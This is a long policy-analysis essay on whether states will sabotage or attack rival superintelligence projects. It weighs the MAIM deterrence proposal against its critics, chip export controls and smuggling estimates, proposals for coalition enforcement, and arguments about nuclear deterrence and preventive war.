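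Arnold adds that spying could make matters worse, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can often steal the research too. If each side expects the other to attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it would get the means to detect them only after the threat had worked. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten things that are not clearly part of a dangerous AI project, which looks a lot like blackmail.

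Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, whose inspections and checks on the location of chips are meant to reduce them. This is a reasonable defence of the advice if governments will accept the inspections, but it does not show that the standoff would be stable before they do. The two kinds of error have opposite effects on the prediction that states will sabotage rival projects, since false alarms would produce more sabotage than the facts justified and missed breakthroughs would produce less.

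The commenter who defended MAIM offers a partial way out of Abecassis's circle. A state could threaten to attack any attempt to build a large underground data centre, making concealment itself grounds for attack. This would not stop rivals from hiding new algorithms.

### Deterrence without retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney mainly object that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who is responsible. Enough of the victim's weapons will survive to destroy the attacker, and the attacker knows all this in advance. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden. A victim of sabotage may not know whom to blame, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work. A company can rebuild a damaged data centre or move its training elsewhere.

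Hendrycks and Khoja think the comparison with nuclear deterrence misses how MAIM is supposed to work, because states would threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished rather than retaliate after an attack. A saboteur therefore does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if the victim could never prove who carried out the sabotage. They liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They call this pre-emption, though most of it would be preventive on the usual definition.

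They are right on both points. But the threat to stop a project depends heavily on whether sabotage would really stop it, and Abecassis doubts that it would. Developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down without stopping, though he warns that this is a limited sample.

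*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary from the same month as the original paper, raises a harder problem. A state threatened with sabotage has little to gain by giving up its project, because it would lose the project just as it would if it carried on and was sabotaged.

A small calculation shows how demanding this makes deterrence. Let *G* be what a state would gain by completing its superintelligence, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, and *K* whatever it would lose from a failed attempt beyond what it would lose by giving up at the start. Carrying on is then the better choice if

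*(1 − s)G > sK*

If the prize is worth 20 times the extra loss, sabotage deters only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If the two are equal, a little over 50 percent is enough. A state whose sabotage is unreliable therefore has a strong reason to threaten further harm. Abecassis expects this to push MAIM from denial towards punishment, with attacks on targets unrelated to AI and a greater risk of war.

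Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that ignores it. Such a state would have to spend money on defences that could otherwise have gone into research, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. They also doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if others responded firmly. The first part of this answer lowers the aim from preventing the project to slowing it. But it does not weaken the prediction of sabotage, because if threats cannot deter a rival, other states will have to sabotage its project or tolerate it.

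### Threats that leaders may not carry out

States that threaten sabotage may also back down. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. A missile strike would be riskier still. Delaney observes that China seemingly cannot launch a long-range strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear, so Washington might mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of a much larger one. The United States may also doubt the threat, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

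Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when little is at stake. They expect attitudes towards harsher measures to change once officials understand the danger, and say that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

The point about routine work makes the lowest steps of the ladder quite believable, although preparing an attack is a much smaller decision than launching one. The historical comparison supports the higher steps less. Governments adopted nuclear deterrence after seeing what the bomb did to two cities. Officials deciding whether to attack an unfinished AI system would have no such demonstration, and perhaps only months to change their minds.

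Rehman and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, in which bad intelligence leads a state to attack too early. They also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this confuses self-defence with aggression, since the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. Their argument depends on the attacker's evidence. If a state sabotages a harmless project, it isn't defending itself, and its victim will see an unprovoked attack.

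Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race for the danger of error. Their claim that "escalation is unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate is too strong, because in Powell's model, rational states facing a large shift of power still avoid war if it would destroy enough of what they would be fighting over. Some of the critics have since proposed ways to depend less on threats. Mazarr favours mutual restraint, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour a more resilient AI industry.

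### Red lines

Wildeford and Delaney ask what level of AI development would be too much. A government can use what strategists call salami slicing, adding computing power and automating research in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Abecassis doubts that even full automation of AI research is a clear line, because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. Companies may also approach full automation without trying to, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers cannot predict exactly how capable it will be.

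Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion is specific enough to serve as a threshold, and that rivals would clearly be justified in disrupting one. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a very destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Governments can discuss thresholds that remain unclear, and a mild act of sabotage can serve as a warning.

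Ambiguity can deter, but the cyberattack example is an easier case than AI development. A state that blacks out a rival's power grid knows it has done so, and the rival notices at once, whereas a state automating its laboratories might cross a rival's limit without realising it, and the rival might not notice for months. In addition, mild sabotage works as a warning only if the target recognises it as sabotage.

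A government's options for stopping a rival depend on how much time it has. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months to years between the start of recursive AI self-improvement and superintelligence. Abecassis thinks the process could move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. A government with a year could try a quiet cyberattack, wait for the reaction, and negotiate, but one with only three weeks would have to skip most of the escalation ladder or do nothing.

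Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments can see these more easily, and acting earlier would leave time for slower tools, including export controls. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. But early limits would also delay useful AI, and a government would find it harder to justify attacking a chip plant than a machine about to escape.

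### If covert sabotage stops working

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that cyberattacks and covert sabotage will make air strikes unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this depends on AI projects having weak security, which may not last. A large project with government backing would have better guards and surveillance, and it could use many AI systems to find and fix faults in its software. If cyberattacks and sabotage stopped working, rivals could threaten only missile attack, and states with weak cyber forces would reach that point first. A state that wrongly believed a secret project was running in a particular data centre might then fire on it and risk nuclear war.

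Hendrycks and Khoja answer that strong defences take a long time to build and would hold a project back. They also treat a determined effort to build them as evidence of hostile intent, which would justify rivals in considering harsher steps. The prospect of such steps may deter some projects from building strong defences. But a laboratory also needs good security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from such groups. Rival states may mistake security against theft for preparation for a bid for dominance.

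Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States instead rejects the whole arrangement, strengthens its data centres, hides its progress, and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. If the strategy worked, rivals could no longer use the easier forms of sabotage and would have good reason to fear retaliation for the more drastic ones. They might therefore make no attempt to stop the project, or they might resort to missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence on these grounds, because they think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater.

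### The premise that carries most weight

Delaney restates the argument as three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the potential saboteur, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects a superintelligence that only the United States has to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
| China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% |
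| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, keeps the United States from building superintelligence alone. The figure would rise to 36 percent if the first claim were certain, or to 42 percent if either of the others were.

The narrower question of whether states will turn to sabotage does not require the third claim, because an attack counts as sabotage even if the United States refuses to back down. The first two claims together come to 42 percent. The second is the weaker one, and most of the objections apply to it. It requires China to notice the project, decide that it has gone too far, accept the danger of retaliation, and have a means of attack that works. The third claim still matters indirectly, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the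 United States to hit back.

Delaney's second claim requires China both to attempt sabotage and to succeed, since a failed attack would not cause a six-month delay. If, for illustration, an attempt had a 75 percent chance of causing that much delay, the 60 percent figure would imply an 80 percent chance that China would try. After factoring in the probability of the first claim, the overall chance of an attempt would be 56 percent. With these numbers, someone who thinks MAIM will probably fail as a deterrent could still expect sabotage without contradiction.

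None of these figures is an estimate for air strikes. Anything from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion would satisfy the second claim, and Delaney considers the severe options much less likely. The figures also leave out other attackers. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

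## The case that economic pressure stays the main tool

A government that fears a rival's AI project can obstruct it without attacking anything. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and China has responded with trade measures and a large effort to build its own chips, not with force.

Governments can tighten or loosen economic pressure in small steps, with far more room for adjustment than a bombing campaign offers. After the 2022 rules barred Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, from selling its A100 to China, the company made slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that Washington restricted those a year later, and that Nvidia then sold a much weaker chip, the H20, until April 2025. Washington lifted its restrictions on the H20 three months later.

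Economic pressure also carries less risk of nuclear war, though this is a stronger reason to prefer it to air strikes than to sabotage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter because their costs are so clear. Smaller attacks can look safer or easier to hide, so a leader who rules out missiles may still be tempted by a cyberattack.

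Allies that would never join a raid can still join an embargo. Their help is essential in AI because the most important suppliers are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce a ban on superintelligence without every country joining. An attack might break up such a coalition, and the attacker could gain very little if former members then resumed sales to the target.

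### Punishing a state and denying it chips

Sanctions work only if the target state expects to lose more from them than it would gain from its AI project. They are therefore weakest when the target's leaders think the project will decide whether their state survives, and those are the cases that frighten other governments most.

Denying a state chips can work even if it values its AI project highly, but a determined state will spend more on substitutes and smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A government that thought its survival was at stake would pay that, so chip controls have to limit how many chips it can get, whatever it pays.

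### Where the supply chain is narrow

The research institute Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output of AI chips at 23 million H100-equivalents and that of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, at 880,000, which is less than 4 percent as much. One H100-equivalent is the rated computing speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also forecast 4 percent for 2026, using very generous assumptions about Huawei's production, and a fall to 2 percent in 2027. The article argued against looser export controls, but its 2026 estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

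China depends least on other countries for chip design. Huawei designs its own chips, although its best one in 2026 has about half the computing speed of an H100. Its software is also a handicap. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

The chipmaking machines are much harder to replace. Factories print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that do this. Export controls keep these machines out of China, and Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

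Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, and China's SMIC makes most of Huawei's. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC is limited more by the quality of its chips than by the quantity. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei.

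Memory is currently the tightest limit. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia uses about half of it. Chinese production is only beginning. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 240,000 of them use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 use a slower kind, and the other 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled.

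A coalition can hold back the whole industry by controlling any one of these steps, and when China overcomes one limit, it runs into another. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing speed per unit of memory should grow from about 3 times to 9 times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

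These comparisons are with a competitor that is growing very fast. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's output, but at least four times the total AI computing power that ChinaTalk thinks China can use today. Chip controls might therefore reassure a government that fears falling behind China, but do much less for one that fears losing control of an AI system. If a dangerous system needs a fixed amount of computing power, China could reach that amount while still far behind the United States.

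### What the controls have done to China's computing power

Controlling who makes chips is easier than controlling where they end up. ChinaTalk added up every source of AI computing power available to Chinese companies:

| Source | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
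| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A second estimate, which ChinaTalk based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, came to nearly the same total. ChinaTalk still trusts the figure only to within a factor of ten. By the median estimates, about half of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips or from renting abroad. The chips counted as Chinese are also partly foreign. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found a TSMC processor and South Korean memory.

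The smuggling figure may be too low. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling through 2025 totaled 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two estimates, one based on indictments and news reports about chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers in China. Publicly alleged cases alone come to nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

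Trade records support the higher estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) concludes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million H100s, though the total may include chips smuggled in 2026. Some of the paper's trade evidence is ambiguous because the customs category also covers ordinary servers, but units from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests they were AI servers.

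Despite the smuggling, China has far less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that, not counting smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that their share had fallen. ChinaTalk, which counts both, estimates the share at a little more than an eighth. The controls probably explain a good part of this gap, but American companies have spent so much on data centres that China's share might have fallen anyway.

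China's own policy also contributes to the shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Since an H200 computes about as fast as an H100, the shipment would have provided two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output. Beijing apparently preferred a worse shortage now to continued dependence on an American supplier. Chinese companies do have some substitutes. Two Chinese chips run AI models 50 to 150 percent faster than Nvidia's H20, according to Morgan Stanley figures in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. But Nvidia had weakened the H20 to satisfy American rules, so beating it does not mean China has caught up.

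### Whether economic pressure is too slow

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that export controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. How long they take to work varies widely. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out during 2026. That control will have taken one to two years to take full effect, so it would be useless against a project six months from completion.

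Cutting off rented computing power works much faster. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres in other countries to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, says it wants to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the chip controls (2026). Kok and colleagues report that within days Tencent warned that its next AI model could take longer, bankers paused a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre, and two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. These early signs of disruption mostly concern future growth. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that the computing power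 Chinese firms could rent abroad would grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about twice Huawei's output for 2026.

ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such a cut-off could delay a project in a crisis. If a six-month project used all 2.8 million H100-equivalents and lost the rented ones on its first day, it would take a little over nine months. If other governments took three months to detect the project and agree on a response, the cut-off would come halfway through and add less than two months. The actual delay would likely be even shorter, because a government secretly trying to build superintelligence would probably use chips in its own country.

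Controls that have been in place for years can do more, because they limit the chips a state has when the crisis begins. If earlier controls had left the same state with half as many chips, the project would take about a year, assuming computing power was the only limit. After three months of detection and debate, other governments would have nine months left instead of three. They could use the extra time for sanctions and negotiation, but also to prepare sabotage, so chip controls make force less urgent without ruling it out.

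Starting economic pressure early also gives the target more time to adapt. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that American controls strengthened Beijing's determination not to rely on any other power in sectors critical to its security. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports that experts expect the latest curbs to hurt in the short term but add to China's incentive to develop its own chips. Chinese analysts quoted in Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) expect much the same. If Epoch AI is right that China will still be far behind in 2030, the United States has some years before China's adaptation becomes a decisive weakness of the controls.

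### Counter-pressure

Sanctions work best against a state that other countries can do without. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, weapons and factory machinery. When it began requiring export licences for several of them in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, some carmakers had to halt production within weeks. That autumn China used its position in rare earths to protect its own imports. It agreed to suspend a further set of rare-earth controls, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands more companies.

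Retaliation makes sanctions more expensive for the governments that impose them. In the invented example from the discussion of formal theory, sanctions were the government's best choice as long as the stake was below 30. If retaliation raises the cost of sanctions from 1 to 7, they are never the best choice. The government then does best to do nothing when the stake is below 20 and to use sabotage when it is above 20. Successful economic retaliation could therefore make covert attacks more attractive. This assumes that the victim cannot tell who sabotaged it, since otherwise it could withhold rare earths in response to sabotage too.

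Allies are also a weak point. A country with a large car industry and no leading AI company may suffer more from a magnet shortage than the United States, and care less about who wins the AI race. China needs to persuade only one important supplier to relax its controls. But China's threat to withhold magnets also weakens with use, because other countries can build rare-earth refineries, just as China is building memory factories.

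### Brundage's steps from chips to security threats

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, describes how states could enforce common safety and security standards for AI. Auditors would check compliance, and violators would face graded responses with clear triggers. Brundage would first make access to new chips, design tools and large cloud services conditional on passing the audits. Governments could stop exports to a violator or even switch off its chips remotely. Further measures include tariffs, limits on financial transactions, visa bans and full trade embargoes, which could affect goods unrelated to AI. Rewards, such as early access to the commercial benefits of AI, would encourage states to keep participating.

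In extreme cases, a coalition of rule-following states would threaten "security actions", including military ones. Brundage's examples of such cases are AI systems that help spread weapons of mass destruction and the removal of human oversight from AI doing high-risk research. He distinguishes these actions from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have broken well-defined standards. Those standards make the threat more predictable, though a state that had never accepted them might not see the difference.

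Under Brundage's proposal, enforcement against a violator that held out would stay economic only while the danger was moderate. The military threat depends on how dangerous the AI system is, and the coalition would not have to wait for an embargo to fail before using force. In the worst cases, the proposal therefore supports the claim that high stakes push enforcement towards force.

Remote off-switches could change this by giving the coalition an economic tool that works in minutes. But they would work only on chips that have them, and a state planning to break the rules would use smuggled or domestic chips for its most important project. It might also see a sudden shutdown of its data centres as sabotage, even if it had agreed to the switches when it bought the chips.

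### Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, think arms control for AI itself will fail. Civilian and military AI look nearly the same, and inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower goal of keeping military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through digital watermarks, special hardware or separate networks. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, would set standards for separating the two and audit each other. Countries outside the group would have to adopt the standards to obtain its military AI or security guarantees.

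Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from firms that do not comply. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost it $600 million a year.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could enforce rules alone, because they think AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or specialised factories. They cite DeepSeek's competitive models as evidence. DeepSeek does show that a company can do a lot with limited hardware, but advanced chips do depend on specialised factories. Judging by the figures for machines and memory, a cartel that included the main suppliers would probably have more power over outsiders than Vaynman and Volpe think.

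Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports to countries that do not accept certain safeguards. The group kept sensitive technology from India until 2008, when India won a contested exemption after showing that it followed nonproliferation norms. The pressure stayed economic for decades, but the suppliers eventually accommodated India even though it had not given up its nuclear weapons.

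An AI cartel could respond to a violator in the same way, by excluding it and waiting. That would be a weak penalty for the United States or China, which could develop military AI without the other members. It would also do nothing to stop a superintelligence project that followed the labelling rules. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their design works only if secret leads are short and reaching AGI first does not give a state a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. If those conditions fail, they expect the temptation to cheat to be too strong for states to reach an agreement.

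## Whether an AI lead would be decisive, and what leaders do if they believe so

Analysts disagree about whether the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming advantage. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that it would gain no such advantage over a country with nuclear weapons. If he is right, nuclear-armed governments need not fear domination by a rival, which is one of their two main reasons for attacking its AI project. They could still have the other reason, the fear that nobody will control the system.

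### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence survives AGI

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first, so even a weak country can make itself too dangerous to invade. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and only 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon expects a state that AGI has made enormously rich to face the same limits against nuclear-armed states.

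To escape a rival's nuclear threat, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. The first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 87 percent. At 99.9 percent each, it would still be 18 percent. In practice, failures would tend to occur together, which makes complete success more likely but leaves more weapons intact when the strike fails.

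The attacker could not test the plan against the real target either. An AI system might estimate the odds of success, but only from simulations, and leaders would struggle to tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

The defender can also act unpredictably. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligence cannot know the choice before the order goes out. Decoys increase the number of targets, and a state can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now. A cyberattack that got through would probably disable those systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

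Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

Fearon concludes that the fear of another country reaching AGI first does not warrant intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attacks. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. AGI would make a state stronger on the battlefield, perhaps enough to seize marginal territory, but the other side could still raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it considered vital.

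Fearon's argument reassures only states whose nuclear forces can survive an attack. Other states could still reasonably fear conquest. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so his argument does little to reassure a government that mainly fears losing control of AI.

### Whether intelligence recursion could outrun the countermeasures

Much of Fearon's argument consists of countermeasures that a state would need time to adopt. If an intelligence recursion produced new threats every few weeks, the defender might never catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. In response to Fearon's doubts about defining something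 nobody can yet conceive of, they argue that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable.

The comparison with gorillas is a good reason for humility about Fearon's conclusion, but it does not show that a disarming strike would be possible. Fearon also argues that if AGI might do anything that physics allows, the only rational course is to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such power. He presents this as a reason not to start by assuming that AGI's capabilities are unlimited. But some people accept a conclusion close to it, including MIRI's researchers, who want to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

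Fearon's stronger point is that turning ideas into weapons takes time, because factories must be built, production organised and soldiers trained. Recursion would speed up research much more than construction, at least until AI systems controlled a large robotic industry. A defender can sometimes respond faster, since sending more submarines to sea takes much less time than building a new system to track them. Delaney similarly argues that even an early superintelligence might find it very hard to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed and intervened. Fearon's case therefore looks strong for a lead of a few months and weaker for a lead of many years.

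### How fast AI is improving, and how long a lead lasts

AI already helps to build AI. Rendall and colleagues point to the crucial role that coding agents now play in AI engineering, and think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible. Recursive self-improvement requires fully automated research, of which coding is only one part, and nobody knows how far the feedback will go. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

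The US lead looks short. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at roughly the same time, partly because DeepSeek's models compete well with Western ones on key benchmarks. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because they leave out unreleased models.

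A six-month lead could become more valuable if AI began recursively improving itself. If this made research ten times faster, the leader would make five years' worth of progress in the six months before its rival reached the same starting point. If it made research twice as fast, the leader would make one year's worth. A rival that then progressed at the same pace would still be six months behind, so the leader would have about six months to turn its better AI into weapons and use them.

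China has far less computing power than the United States, so its recursive self-improvement could run more slowly and the gap could widen. But Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying could make any advantage short-lived. On present evidence, an American lead would probably be decisive only if recursive self-improvement were extremely fast, or if it depended so heavily on computing power that China could not keep up.

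### What leaders believe

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how quickly it arrives or what it can do. Enthusiasts have claimed that AGI would provide overwhelming offensive power, an effective defence against nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an enemy's politics. A leader who expects a rival to gain any of these has a motive to stop that rival, even if Fearon's analysis is correct.

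Fearon doubts that a state would plan a nuclear attack just because it believed a first strike was more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack.

An invented example shows how much leaders' beliefs can matter. In the earlier figures, sabotage has a 50 percent chance of success and brings the attacker a loss of 10, while a strike has a 70 percent chance and brings a loss of 100. In this example, losing the AI race means a loss of 10,000 if the winner dominates the state and 50 if the winner gains only a modest lead. If a strike carries no risk of nuclear war, it is the better choice once leaders see more than about a 4 percent chance that the winner would dominate. If a strike has a 5 percent chance of causing a nuclear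 war as bad as domination, that threshold rises to 29 percent. If the risk of nuclear war is 20 percent, sabotage is always the better choice, even if leaders are certain that a winning rival would dominate them.

Fearon's argument implies both that domination is less likely and that the target of a strike will still be able to retaliate. Even leaders who are unconvinced that domination is less likely therefore have a reason not to bomb. If the target has no nuclear weapons, a small suspicion that it could come to dominate might be enough to prompt a strike.

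It is unclear how far leaders hold such beliefs now. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That need not mean he expects AI to disarm China. Mazarr judged early in 2026 that neither government believed a moment of strategic defeat was approaching. He reported that Chinese experts mostly thought that the competition was gradual and that the spread of AI through the economy mattered as much as having the best model.

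Mueller points out that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could, and try to use the technology better. In that case, an attack would destroy research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders may also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

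### When preventive attack becomes most likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), examines when beliefs like these would lead to war. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four variables in the paper's framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

The first is how much leaders expect AGI to shift power. The pressure to attack is greatest if they think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, lagging states have time to catch up. A gap of about six months is some evidence against a lasting advantage, though it may not reassure leaders who expect AI to speed up its own development.

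The second variable is whether an attack would work, since a government gains little by delaying a rival for a few weeks. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A project that depends on one enormous data centre would be a far more tempting target than one that can move its work among many.

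The third variable is the harm an attack would bring on the attacker, including retaliation. Clark quotes the warning that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought they faced permanent subjection to enemies committed to their destruction and could attack without starting a general war. They would need to hold both beliefs, because a leader who expects the attack to cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has no reason to launch it.

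The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as a series of excessive demands from the rival once it is stronger. Britain has little reason to bomb American data centres, however powerful American AI becomes. A Chinese government that expected to fight the United States over Taiwan anyway might prefer to fight before AGI arrived.

Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Both concern military attack, so the risk of covert cyber sabotage could still be much higher.

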